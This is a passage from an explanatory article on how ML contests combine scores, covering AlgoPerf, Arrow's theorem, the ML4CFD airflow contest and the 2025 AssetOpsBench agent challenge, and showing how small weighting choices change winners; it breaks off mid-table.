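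Suppose entries A and B compete on two workloads, and a third entry, C, then joins them.

| | Time on workload 1 | Time on workload 2 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| B | 19 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| C | 5 | Fails | | 0.50 |

Without C, A's ratios are 1 and 2, which earn 1 and 0.67 points. B's are 1.9 and 1, which earn 0.70 and 1, so B wins narrowly. C halves the best time on the first workload, which doubles A's and B's ratios there. A's ratio rises from 1 to 2, so A loses 0.33 points, while B's rises from 1.9 to 3.8, so B loses 0.63. A now beats B, although their times are unchanged and C finishes last.

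### The eighth-placed entry and first place

Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, won the contest under external tuning with a score of 0.78. Shampoo uses matrices that combine information from many weights, whereas Adam, the popular method that many of the entries build on, scales the step for each weight separately. Schedule Free AdamW, by Aaron Defazio, Alice Yang and Konstantin Mishchenko of Meta and Samsung, came second with 0.71. It doesn't use the usual schedule for reducing the step size.

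The table gives the two entries' ratios, calculated from the rounded times that Kasimbeg and colleagues published.

| Workload | Fastest entry | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Distributed Shampoo | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| MRI scans | Schedule Free AdamW and CASPR Adaptive, equal after rounding | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | Generalized Adam | Failed | Failed |
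| Photographs, ViT | Distributed Shampoo | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Speech, Conformer | Amos | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | Amos | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Molecules | CASPR Adaptive | 1.50 | Not counted |
| Translation | Schedule Free AdamW | 2.42 | 1.00 |

Schedule Free AdamW trained the molecule network in about 2.4 times CASPR Adaptive's time, which would normally have earned it about half a point. But the limit of four times the fastest run also applied to the variants. Schedule Free AdamW took five times as long as CASPR Adaptive on the molecule variant, so it lost its result on the original as well. Three other entries whose times looked valid, and the organisers' baseline, lost their molecule results in the same way because CASPR Adaptive was so fast.

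CASPR Adaptive came eighth because it got no points on half the workloads. Without it, Schedule Free AdamW's time on the molecule variant would have been about 3.2 times the fastest, which is within the limit. The recalculated scores would be 0.81 for Schedule Free AdamW and 0.80 for Distributed Shampoo. The published times are rounded, so such a small lead is uncertain, but removing the eighth-place entry turns Distributed Shampoo's clear win into a virtual tie.

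Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking eight times, leaving out a different workload each time, and concluded that the results are robust to the choice of workloads. That is fair for most of the ranking, but the winner changed in one case. Distributed Shampoo stayed first in the other seven, while Schedule Free AdamW won by 0.81 to 0.77 without the molecule workload.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also found that ignoring the variants would have changed the ranking only by swapping Amos and CASPR Adaptive. The order at the top would have stayed the same, but according to the published times, the winner's lead would have shrunk from 0.07 to about 0.01. The researchers recommend replacing the variants in future contests with one or two new workloads, because the variants take so much work.

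The ranking mostly reflects reliability. Distributed Shampoo scored no points on one workload, the next five entries (including the baseline) on two each, Amos on three, the next three on four each, and the last on all eight. No entry ranked above one that failed on fewer workloads. This is sensible for someone choosing an algorithm for an unfamiliar task, since an algorithm that never reaches the target is of little use, however fast it is elsewhere.

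### Arrow's theorem

Voting theorists have studied this kind of reversal for decades. If the workloads are voters and the entries are candidates, an aggregation rule is a way of counting votes. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. He showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

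- It produces a ranking whatever the voters' preferences are.
- If every voter puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Whether A finishes above B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on any other candidate.
- No single voter decides the result regardless of the others.

The example with A, B and C breaks the third condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. A is faster on the first workload and B on the second, whether or not C takes part, yet adding C reverses their order. An existing entrant can also reverse the order. If C had taken part from the start with a time of 40 on the first workload, B would have ranked above A, and C could have reversed them by improving its time to 5.

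AlgoPerf's organisers could have kept new entries from affecting the others' scores by dividing each time by the baseline's instead of the fastest entry's, and setting the limits for the variants in the same way. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers rules that use only rankings, and the organisers had the actual times.

Kasimbeg and colleagues did calculate one measure with this property, the average speed-up over the baseline. They divided each entry's times by the baseline's and took the geometric mean (the eighth root of the product of the eight ratios). The winner, Distributed Shampoo, still came first, but narrowly. It needed 28% less time than the baseline on average, and Schedule Free AdamW needed 27% less.

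Average speed-up can be very generous to algorithms that fail. It needs a number for every workload, so the organisers assumed that a failed run would have reached the target just after the time limit. CASPR Adaptive came third on this measure, at 24%, despite its many failures. The performance profile treats failures more strictly, which is a good reason to prefer it for choosing a reliable algorithm, but the organisers could have kept that strictness without tying every score to the fastest rival.

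### Five competitions and benchmarks, six voting rules

Arrow's theorem implies that every rule based on rankings can go wrong, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with real results. In *Judging competitions and benchmarks*, Pavão, Vaccaro and Guyon tested six rules on results from five competitions and benchmarks, one of them artificial. These ranged from 13 to 292 algorithms and from 22 to 76 tasks.

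Three of the rules were the mean score, the median score and the average rank. The other three compare the algorithms in pairs:

- **Success rate** is the share of tasks on which an algorithm beats a rival, averaged over all rivals.
- **Copeland's method** gives an algorithm one point for each rival that it beats on more tasks than it loses, and half a point for a tie.
- **Relative difference** divides the difference between two scores by their sum, then averages over tasks and rivals. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.3/1.5, or 0.2.

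To judge the rules, Pavão and colleagues used the bootstrap to draw new sets of tasks and algorithms. They measured how much each rule's ranking changed when the tasks changed and when the algorithms changed. To measure generalisation, they compared the ranking on the drawn tasks with the rankings on the tasks left out. They also recorded the winner's average rank across tasks and how often a rule gave first place to the algorithm that beat every rival head to head, if there was one.

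The mean and median were perfectly stable when the set of algorithms changed, because an algorithm's mean or median score doesn't depend on its rivals. But they did poorly at picking winners and at predicting results on new tasks. Average rank beat both on everything except this stability. In medical contests, by contrast, averaging scores before ranking kept the winner more stable, probably because those contests scored every patient on the same scale. Scores from unrelated tasks can differ so much in range that a few tasks dominate the mean.

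Copeland's method and relative difference did best overall. If one algorithm beats every rival head to head, Copeland's method always ranks it first. Among the rules that compare algorithms, it was also the most stable when the entrants changed. Success rate was very sensitive to such changes, especially when near-copies of an existing entry were added. Relative difference was by far the most stable when the tasks changed, and Pavão and colleagues recommend it.

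Their explanation for that stability makes the recommendation less convincing. When two groups of tasks rank the algorithms in exactly opposite orders, the other five rules produce a tie, but relative difference still picks a winner. It ranks an algorithm that scores 2 and 2 above one that scores 3 and 1 if higher scores are better, and does the reverse if lower scores are better, as with training times. This built-in preference is part of the reason the rule's result changes less often, and a user who wants predictable training times may not share it.

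Pavão and colleagues also measured how similar the algorithms' rankings were across the tasks in each benchmark, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The real benchmarks had values between 0.27 and 0.60. Any sensible rule would give the same result if the rankings were identical, but with this much disagreement, the winner depends partly on which rule the organisers use.

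### The probability of winning on a new task

Organisers could replace the score with each entry's probability of coming first on the next task. The simplest estimate is the share of past tasks that the entry won. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, argues that this estimate ignores useful information, because an algorithm that often comes second is more likely to win next time than one that often comes last.

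His method gives each place a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An algorithm's estimated probability of winning is the share of tasks on which it came first times the first weight, plus the share on which it came second times the second weight, and so on. He usually stops at third place. The table shows a small example with five tasks, using weights of 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19, which he obtained for a comparison of 51 algorithms.

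| | First places | Second places | Third places | Share of wins | Painsky's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 36% |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% | 31% |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 33% |

X has the fewest wins but the highest estimate, because it is always close to the top. To choose the weights, the method leaves out one task at a time, calculates the probabilities from the rest, and checks how much probability it gave to the winner of the omitted task. It keeps the weights that do best on average.

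Painsky applied this to TabZilla, a set of difficult prediction tasks on tables of data. XGBoost, the program that became popular during the Higgs contest, had won as many tasks as a similar program called CatBoost, so each had an estimated 27% probability of winning. But XGBoost had come second 16 times and CatBoost only five, so the new method gave XGBoost 28% and CatBoost 24%.

He then tested the estimates on tasks he had set aside. His method's average loss was 1.78, compared with 1.86 for counting wins, which is roughly like raising the probability given to the actual winner from 16% to 17%. The gains in two other large comparisons were smaller. Counting second and third places therefore helps, but only slightly.

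A probability of winning is easier to understand than an average rank, and it shows how often the overall winner can be expected to lose. It still depends on which other algorithms are entered. If someone enters a near-copy of the best algorithm, the two will split the wins and each will look worse. For this reason, Painsky kept only one version of each algorithm from a study with 179 entries. His estimates also use only ranks, so a win by a second counts as much as a win by a day.

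Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on two of AlgoPerf's eight workloads, which suggests a 25% chance of being fastest on a new one. That estimate is very uncertain. Even if new workloads resembled these eight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 65%. Eight workloads are enough to show that an algorithm is fairly reliable, but far too few to estimate how often it would be fastest.

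### Choosing a method for one task

Distributed Shampoo is a reasonable first choice for a new task, since it failed only once and was usually close to the fastest. For a particular task, though, another method is often faster. Someone training a translation network like the one in the contest would finish in 59% less time with Schedule Free AdamW than with Distributed Shampoo. On the molecule network, CASPR Adaptive, which placed eighth overall, needed a third less time than the winner.

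Amos, in seventh place, was the fastest on both speech workloads, DeepSpeech and Conformer, though its win on DeepSpeech may be partly due to the software it used. Entrants could use either of two frameworks, JAX or PyTorch, and the organisers reduced the largest speed gap between them from 68% to 12%. On DeepSpeech, the same standard algorithm still took 10% longer in PyTorch than in JAX. Distributed Shampoo, written in PyTorch, took 9% longer there than Amos, which used JAX. Amos's win on Conformer is more convincing, because the margin was similar even though PyTorch was slightly faster on that workload. The two leading entries both used PyTorch, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

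The self-tuning winner kept its rank more reliably when the workloads changed, but it was not the best choice for every task. This entry, a version of Schedule Free AdamW with one fixed group of settings, scored 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the organisers' baseline, and it stayed first whichever workload Kasimbeg and colleagues left out. No other entry scored above 0.33. The winner's average advantage over the baseline was 8%, but it was slower on three of the seven workloads that both completed, and took 35% longer on DeepSpeech. Like every other self-tuning entry, it failed on ResNet-50.

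Kasimbeg and colleagues also scored this entry under the external-tuning rules. It was 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both trained, although the baseline could try five groups of settings at once. Yet its score of 0.48 would have put it in eighth place, two places below the baseline. According to the published times, this is because it took more than four times as long as the fastest entry on the click and molecule variants, so two successful runs counted as failures.

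Users with a limited budget also need to consider total machine time. On the seven workloads that both could train, Distributed Shampoo was 24% faster than the self-tuning winner. But its external tuning runs five machines in parallel until one reaches the target, so it would use 5 × 0.76 = 3.8 times as much machine time. A company in a hurry might accept this, but a student with one machine would do better with the self-tuning entry.

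Neither ranking covers large language models, because none of the eight workloads involved training one. Wen found that algorithms using matrices, as Shampoo does, lose much of their speed advantage as models grow. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, a common version of Adam, on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Distributed Shampoo's lead over the baseline may therefore be much smaller on the models that cost the most to train.

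A contest on a single task can also produce a widely useful algorithm. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight processors as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). Muon, one of the matrix methods that Wen found to be fastest, was a contribution to this contest, and developers have since used it for large models such as Kimi K2. With only one task, the organisers need no rule for combining scores, and a new entrant cannot reverse the order of two existing times. But entrants can change the network and the low-level code as well as the training algorithm, so a record time does not isolate the algorithm's effect the way AlgoPerf does.

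MLCommons has replaced the one-off contest with a leaderboard that accepts entries at any time. Its working group decides which ones to test based on the computing time available and how promising each method looks. Ecosyste.ms' *mlcommons/algorithmic-efficiency issues and pull requests*, a log of changes to the benchmark's software, shows that the developers revised the time limits in 2025 and started work on a language-model workload. If the organisers keep dividing by the fastest time, any new entry could change the order of existing entries.

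## The 2024 airflow simulation contest: what it means to outscore the reference solver

AlgoPerf's organisers scored each training method against its fastest rival. The organisers of ML4CFD, a 2024 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also scored OpenFOAM, the program that the entries were meant to replace. OpenFOAM calculates how air flows around an object. It scored 82.5 out of 100 and the winning entry scored 84.68, although the organisers had used OpenFOAM's results as the correct answers.

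Engineers designing a wing compare many possible cross-sections, and the solver OpenFOAM takes about 25 minutes to simulate each one. A surrogate, a program trained on earlier simulations, can predict the result in seconds. IRT SystemX, the French research institute that ran the contest, reported 237 participants and more than 650 submissions. Ten entries appear on the final leaderboard.

Entrants trained their programs on only 103 simulations. For each new wing section, a program had to predict the air's velocity, pressure and turbulence at about 180,000 points. The organisers tested each program on 200 simulations with conditions like those in the training data and 496 in which the air generally moved faster or slower.

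### How the score worked

The score had three parts:

score = 0.4 × machine-learning performance + 0.3 × physics + 0.3 × unfamiliar conditions

Machine-learning performance covered accuracy and speed under familiar conditions. Accuracy counted for three-quarters of the first and third parts, and speed counted for the other quarter. The physics part depended only on accuracy.

| Part | Measurements | Points for accuracy | Points for speed |
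|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning performance | Two components of velocity, pressure, pressure on the wing's surface, turbulence | 30 | 10 |
| Physics | Two measures each for drag and lift | 30 | None |
| Unfamiliar conditions | All nine of the above | 22.5 | 7.5 |

For each measurement, the organisers set two thresholds and gave an entry 0, 1 or 2 points for an unacceptable, acceptable or great result. They added up the points and divided by the maximum, so an entry with three great results and one acceptable one got 7/8 of the credit.

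For speed, they divided the solver's time by the entry's time to get the speed-up, and then calculated

speed = log₁₀(speed-up) / log₁₀(10,000)

with a maximum of 1. A program as fast as the solver got 0, one 100 times faster got 0.5, and one 10,000 times faster got 1. Each tenfold gain was worth the same 4.4 points, whereas the trade-off rate in TrackML's formula varied with speed.

The speed formula and its 10,000-fold limit come from an appendix to *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on the results. The appendix describes a trial edition that ended in March 2024, but the formula also reproduces the total scores of the main contest's four prize-winning entries to within 0.01 points.

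### Why the solver scored only 82.5

According to IRT SystemX's *Evaluation*, OpenFOAM's accuracy was perfect by definition because the organisers used its own results as the reference, so it got all 82.5 points for accuracy. Its speed-up over itself was 1, whose logarithm is zero, so it got none of the 17.5 points for speed.

The published totals and speed-ups show how many points each entry earned for accuracy and how many for speed:

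| Program | Speed-up | Accuracy (of 82.5) | Speed (of 17.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMGP, first prize | 163 | 75.0 | 9.7 | 84.68 |
| OpenFOAM | 1 | 82.5 | 0 | 82.50 |
| OB-GNN, second prize | 319 | 66.5 | 11.0 | 77.45 |
| MARIO, third prize | 617 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 71.20 |
| GeoMPNN, student prize | 513 | 38.8 | 11.9 | 50.60 |

MMGP lost 7.5 points for accuracy and gained 9.7 for speed, which put it 2.2 points ahead of the reference solver, OpenFOAM. No entry could score higher than OpenFOAM on accuracy, because the contest counted any difference from OpenFOAM's results as an error. OpenFOAM solves averaged equations and uses a simplified model of turbulence, so it only approximates real airflow, and a program that predicted real airflow better would have lost accuracy points.

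In their preprint's abstract, the organisers presented the result as a sign that surrogates could outperform traditional solvers "under tailored criteria". In the conference version, *ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025), they added that the winner was not necessarily better overall, even for this task, and that the result did not mean the winner could replace OpenFOAM. This correction was needed because a reader who saw only the two scores could easily have thought otherwise.

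The winner, MMGP from the French aerospace company Safran, did not use a neural network. It stretches the grid of points around each wing section to fit one common shape, so that positions are roughly comparable between simulations. It then summarises each flow in a few dozen numbers and predicts those numbers with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that works well with few examples. Training took less than 10 minutes without a graphics processor. The other three prize-winning entries used neural networks and ran two to four times faster, but they were less accurate.

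### Where a different speed weight changes the order

The organisers suggest that the ranking did not fully reflect the neural networks' speed because accuracy counted three times as much as speed. The published scores are detailed enough to test this. The table shows what the totals would have been if speed had made up a different share of the first and third parts of the score, with the physics part unchanged.

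| Share for speed | MMGP | OB-GNN | MARIO | GeoMPNN | OpenFOAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 48.2 | **93.0** |
| 25% (used) | **84.7** | 77.5 | 71.2 | 50.6 | 82.5 |
| 50% | **78.1** | 75.0 | 71.3 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| 75% | 71.5 | **72.5** | 71.3 | 58.5 | 47.5 |

MMGP stays ahead of the other entries until speed makes up about 69% of the two parts' combined weight. OB-GNN then leads until MARIO overtakes it at about 87%. The contest's ranking therefore does not depend much on the exact speed weight, though entrants might have built different programs if they had known speed would count for more.

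MMGP's lead over OpenFOAM is much more fragile. At a share of 20% instead of 25%, the two would have tied at 86.0, and at any lower share OpenFOAM would have won. Physics offers no basis for choosing 25% over 20%.

The neural networks gained little from their extra speed, mainly because of the logarithm. MARIO was 3.8 times as fast as MMGP but earned only 2.5 more points for it. If the organisers had used the speed-up itself, divided by 10,000, MARIO would have gained even less, with about 1.1 points for speed compared with 0.3 for MMGP.

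### Errors that cost nothing

MMGP got full marks for all five measurements under familiar conditions, just as OpenFOAM did. Its predictions were not perfect, but they only had to be better than the threshold for a great result. The 7.5 points it lost for accuracy therefore reflect only part of the gap between its accuracy and the solver's.

The organisers published the trial edition's thresholds, along with the results of a simple neural network that they provided as a baseline:

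| Measurement | Full credit | Half credit | Baseline's result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity, error | Below 0.1 | Below 0.2 | 0.209 | None |
| Vertical velocity, error | Below 0.1 | Below 0.2 | 0.145 | Half |
| Pressure, error | Below 0.02 | Below 0.1 | 0.193 | None |
| Surface pressure, error | Below 0.08 | Below 0.2 | 0.426 | None |
| Turbulence, error | Below 0.5 | Below 1.0 | 0.277 | Full |
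| Drag, relative error | Below 1 | Below 10 | 16.3 | None |
| Lift, relative error | Below 0.2 | Below 0.5 | 0.366 | Half |
| Drag, rank correlation | Above 0.8 | Above 0.5 | −0.04 | None |
| Lift, rank correlation | Above 0.98 | Above 0.94 | 0.957 | Half |

The baseline's error for horizontal velocity was just above the limit of 0.2, so it earned no credit. Under unfamiliar conditions, its error for vertical velocity was 0.1996, just below the same limit, so it earned half credit. Cutting that error almost in half, to 0.101, would still have earned only half credit.

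Entrants therefore had an incentive to work on whichever measurement was closest to a threshold. Reducing a velocity error under familiar conditions from 0.201 to 0.199 would have raised the total by 3 points, as much as making the program almost five times faster. AlgoPerf's quality targets had a similar effect, because a run that just missed its target counted as a failure.

The threshold for drag was especially generous. A relative error of 1 means the prediction is off by 100% of the true value, so a program that predicted almost no drag for every wing section would have had an average error just below 1 and received full credit for that measurement. It would have received no credit for the rank correlation, which measures whether a program puts the wing sections in the right order.

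For the main contest, the organisers made the scoring stricter. Helwig, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built GeoMPNN, report in *A Geometry-Aware Message Passing Neural Network for Modeling Aerodynamics over Airfoils* that the winner of the trial edition, an earlier version of MMGP, scored 81.29 under the old rules and 47.04 under the new ones. OpenFOAM scored 82.5 both times, because its errors are zero and so meet any threshold. The earlier MMGP was therefore about one point or about 35 points behind the solver, depending on how much error the organisers accepted.

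MMGP's score rose from 47.04 to 84.68 under stricter rules, which makes the 2024 version more impressive. An engineer would still need to see the actual errors. A score that falls steadily as errors grow would have kept more of this information, but the organisers would have had to decide how much each error matters.

### Was the second program 319 or 7,000 times faster?

The organisers' report gives two speed-ups for OB-GNN. The results table lists 319, but the program's developers, in their part of the report, claim 7,000, based on 220 milliseconds per wing section against 25 minutes for OpenFOAM.

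The two figures use different definitions. The developers counted only inference, the time a trained program takes to make its predictions. The organisers added evaluation, which includes calculating the errors, to both times:

speed-up = (solver time + evaluation time) / (inference time + evaluation time)

Some participants objected during the contest, with good reason. Speed-up usually refers to inference alone, and the organisers' own scoring rules defined it that way. An engineer using a surrogate also has no correct answers to compare its predictions with, so part of the evaluation would never take place in practice.

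Yagoubi and colleagues defend their choice with Amdahl's law, under which the unaccelerated part of a process limits the total speed-up. If evaluation takes 1% of the original time, even an instant prediction makes the whole process only about 100 times faster. It makes sense to count the time spent preparing the data and calculating lift and drag from the predicted flow, since engineers have to do both, but counting the time spent calculating errors is harder to justify.

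Evaluation time probably does not explain the whole difference. If the solver took 1,500 seconds, MARIO's recorded speed-up of 617 means that its inference and evaluation together took about 2.4 seconds. Even if evaluation took all of that time, and equally long for every entry, OB-GNN's reported inference time of 0.22 seconds should have given a speed-up of about 570. Its recorded speed-up of 319 implies at least 2.3 seconds of inference, ten times what its developers reported. They may have used a faster machine or left out some preparation, such as connecting each point to its neighbours.

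The organisers checked that leaving out evaluation time would not have changed the ranking. But if they had accepted the 7,000-fold speed-up, OB-GNN would have scored 83.3. It would still have finished behind MMGP, but it would have become the second entry to "outscore" OpenFOAM, without any change to its predictions.

Some researchers still report speed-ups based on inference time alone. *DD-RNO* (2026), for example, reports 144 milliseconds for a newer program on the same data and about 1,500 seconds for OpenFOAM, a speed-up of about 10,000 times. The newer program ran on a graphics processor and OpenFOAM ran on a single processor core, so some of the speed-up may come from the hardware.

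The contest's main result also depends on hardware. If OpenFOAM had run a little over three times as fast, for example on more cores, MMGP's speed-up would have fallen to about 52 and the two would have tied. The organisers say they tried to match the processors fairly, but recommend that future contests standardise computing budgets or energy use.

Neither definition includes the time it takes to build a surrogate. The 103 training simulations took about 43 hours, and the organisers allowed up to 48 hours of training in the main phase. MMGP trained in minutes, so it would save time overall after about 104 new wing sections. A program as fast as MARIO that trained for the full 48 hours would do so only after about 219. For 1,000 new sections, MMGP would take about 46 hours in total, the program that trained for 48 hours would take 92, and OpenFOAM would take 417. At that scale, an engineer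 would gain more from quick training than from cutting prediction time from nine seconds to two.

### Which program would help an engineer choose a wing?

The separate scores support MMGP's first place among the entries. These are the shares of the available accuracy credit, calculated from the published scores with speed removed:

| Entry | Familiar conditions | Drag and lift | Unfamiliar conditions |
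|---|---|---|---|
| MMGP | 100% | 87.5% | 83% |
| OB-GNN | 80% | 87.5% | 72% |
| MARIO | 80% | 75% | 56% |
| GeoMPNN | 50% | 50% | 39% |

No entry in the table beats a higher-ranked one in any column, so the accuracy ranking doesn't depend on how much weight each column gets. This is better evidence for the ranking than the total score is. All four programs did worse under unfamiliar conditions than under familiar ones.

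The unfamiliar conditions were still fairly close to the training data. The organisers varied the Reynolds number, which in this contest mostly reflects air speed. It ranged from 3 to 5 million in training and was either 2 to 3 million or 5 to 6 million in this test. The wing sections all came from the same two standard families, so the results give little evidence of how the programs would handle a new kind of shape.

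MMGP and OB-GNN tied on drag and lift, each one step short of full marks. The organisers call this part "physics compliance", but it measures whether the forces calculated from the predicted flow are about right, and does not directly test whether the flow obeys physical laws such as conservation of mass. The measure is a reasonable proxy for an engineer who mainly wants the forces.

*NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' proposal for the contest, describes the practical goal as finding the wing section with the most lift for its drag. To do this, a program has to put the sections in roughly the right order. In a test by MARIO's developers, the rank correlation between predicted and true values (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) was 0.997 for lift but only 0.10 for drag. An engineer could use MARIO to find sections with high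 lift, but would learn almost nothing about which of them had low drag.

Drag is harder to predict than lift because it depends heavily on a thin layer of air next to the wing. When MARIO's developers removed an input that marks this layer, the average drag error rose from 0.79 to 4.78, while the lift error rose only from 0.12 to 0.15. Under the trial edition's thresholds, MARIO would have got full credit for its drag error of 0.79 and for both lift measures, but none for ranking wing sections by drag. That would give it 75%, the same as its physics score in the contest, so a program that could not rank wing sections by drag may have received three-quarters of the physics points.

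Repeated feedback could also have affected the results. Entrants could submit up to 10 times a day, and according to IRT SystemX's *Harnessing Machine Learning for Computational Fluid Dynamics in Airfoil Design*, they would have continuous access to their total score during the ten-week main phase. The organisers had planned to use a private test set for the final ranking but had to use public data, and they acknowledge that entrants may have overfitted to it. They ran each final submission seven times, which reduces the effect of chance in training but can't reveal overfitting to the test cases. MMGP's seven-point lead over OB-GNN is large enough that mild overfitting probably did not decide first place, but its two-point lead over OpenFOAM is less than the value of a single step on one drag or lift measure.

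## Two contests between AI agents in 2025

In a 2025 contest on industrial maintenance, the winner beat the runner-up by 0.227 points out of 100. The entries were AI agents, programs in which a language model splits a job into steps, calls other software to carry them out and writes an answer. The tasks came from *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 140 questions about industrial equipment. One question is which types of failure the supply temperature sensor can detect in Chiller 6, a cooling machine.

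The contest ran on Codabench from September to November 2025, with IBM researchers among the organisers. Entrants could change how the agent split a question into steps in the planning track, and how it carried out those steps in the execution track. Everyone used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and 24 scored above zero. Only 11 scored above zero in both tracks, which they needed for a final rank.

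Entrants never saw the questions. After each attempt they learned how many of 11 public tasks their agent had completed, with a breakdown of what went wrong. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden tasks.

### A lead smaller than one task

The organisers calculated a score for each track and then combined the two:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × text match

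final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

The public and hidden scores are percentages of tasks completed, and the text match is an automatic measure of meaning. On Kaggle the private score alone decides the winner, but here the public score, which entrants had been watching for weeks, counted twice as much as the hidden one.

| | Planning, public | Planning, hidden | Execution, public | Execution, hidden | Planning track | Execution track | Final |
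|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smart Maintenance Crew | 71.43 | 45.45 | 72.73 | 45.45 | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 |
| 2. WaterLevel | 72.73 | 54.55 | 63.64 | 54.55 | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 |
| 4. BlueCube | 72.73 | 54.55 | 45.45 | 63.64 | 60.049 | 46.406 | 51.863 |

The winner's final score is 0.4 × 56.528 + 0.6 × 57.318 = 57.002, and the runner-up's is 0.4 × 60.049 + 0.6 × 54.593 = 56.775. With 11 tasks in each set, one more hidden planning task adds 1.1 points to the final score, and one more public execution task adds 3.3. The runner-up, WaterLevel, would therefore have won by completing one more task of any kind.

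WaterLevel also completed six hidden tasks in each track, while the winner completed five. If the public and hidden scores had counted equally, WaterLevel would have led the winner by 60.9 to 58.8. On hidden tasks alone, it would have led the winner by 54.5 to 45.5, but BlueCube would have beaten both with 60.0. Eleven hidden tasks are no more reliable than 11 public ones, so this result does not show that BlueCube's agent was the best.

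The winner's public planning score of 71.43% is also odd. It equals five-sevenths, which an agent that passes or fails each of 11 tasks cannot score, so some tasks may be missing from that run. If the agent had passed 8 of 11 tasks, the team's lead would have grown to about 0.54 points, but with 7 the team would have come second.

Third place was even closer, with LostSouls beating BlueCube by 0.001 points. Both teams' unrounded scores from completed tasks alone are exactly 51.818, so only the text match and rounding separated them.

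### A 10% weight that did almost nothing

The text-match score ran from 0 to 1, while the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100. A perfect text match therefore added 0.1 points to a track score instead of 10, and no team gained more than about 0.05 points from it.

The published scores imply that the winner's text-match scores were about 0.35 in planning and 0.45 in execution, while WaterLevel's were 0.46 and 0.44. On the intended scale, these would have added about 4.1 points to the winner's final score and 4.5 to WaterLevel's. WaterLevel would then have won by roughly 61.2 to 61.1. Patel and colleagues put its lead at 0.126 points and found that the correction also swaps third and fourth place.

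They note that an audit of the scoring program before the results came out would have caught the mistake. Even a list of each term's maximum contribution (60, 30 and 0.1 points) would have exposed it. But the corrected lead is smaller than the official one, so it is no better evidence that WaterLevel had the best agent. A shared first place, like the one in the HeiChole surgical contest, would have described the result more accurately.

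### Eighty versions of the formula

The organisers gave execution more weight because they considered it harder and more relevant to real use. That is a reason to give execution more than half the weight, but not to choose 60% over 55%. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won by 57.32 to 56.92, and the teams would have tied if execution had counted for about 56%.

Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking 80 times to see how much such choices mattered. They varied the weight of execution from 0 to 100% and multiplied the text match by factors from 1 to 100. The official winner came first in only 44% of these settings. The average Kendall's tau between the official ranking and the alternatives was 0.61, so the order below first place changed too.

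The 44% depends on the choice of settings, and some are unreasonable, such as giving one of a contest's two tracks no weight. Based on the published scores, Smart Maintenance Crew leads on the official text-match scale at almost any execution weight above 56%, and on the corrected scale it needs about 62%. WaterLevel leads or ties for the lead at lower weights.

If only execution weights between 50% and 70% are reasonable, the official winner leads over about two-thirds of that range on the official scale and two-fifths on the corrected one. This narrower test supports the original conclusion that the teams were almost equal overall, with WaterLevel better at planning and Smart Maintenance Crew better at execution, at least on the public tasks.

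### Did the public score predict the hidden one?

The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 entries in planning and −0.13 across 13 entries in execution. Patel and colleagues concluded that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance.

Thirteen entries are too few to support such a strong conclusion. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the execution correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is possible. The published p-value of 0.71 fits 11 entries better than 13, and with 11 the interval would be slightly wider. The interval for the planning correlation is about 0.36 to 0.87. The public score was probably more informative for planning than for execution, but the data cannot show that it was useless for execution.

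The scores were also very coarse. Each task was worth 9.1 points, so the 13 execution entries had only five different public scores between them. The winner's fall from 72.7 on the public execution tasks to 45.5 on the hidden ones was a difference of only three tasks, from eight to five.

Chance could easily cause a fall of that size. Agents almost never completed three of the public tasks and four of the hidden ones, which left eight public and seven hidden tasks that they could realistically complete. An agent with a 75% chance of completing each of these would have only a 10% chance of completing all eight public tasks in one attempt, but a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Teams could make up to 50 attempts, and the organisers kept the best one. The same agent would have a 56% chance of completing five or fewer of the seven hidden tasks.

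This is a form of leaderboard overfitting. The hidden questions that Patel and colleagues published are mostly rewordings of the public ones, so chance is a likelier explanation than a real difference in skill between the two sets. For example, one public question asks for all of a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asks for those in the first week of June. Patel and colleagues describe the hidden tasks as coming from unseen classes of equipment, but Chiller 3 is the only machine in the hidden questions that doesn't also appear in the public ones.

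If the public and hidden rankings disagree on such similar questions, chance probably has a large effect on both. The 11 tasks in the hidden set are too few for a reliable ranking, even though they were kept secret.

### No agent could handle work orders

A breakdown by task type is more useful than the ranking to anyone considering these agents. The percentages below are averages of the per-question results.

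| Type of task | Tasks in each set | Completed, public | Completed, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
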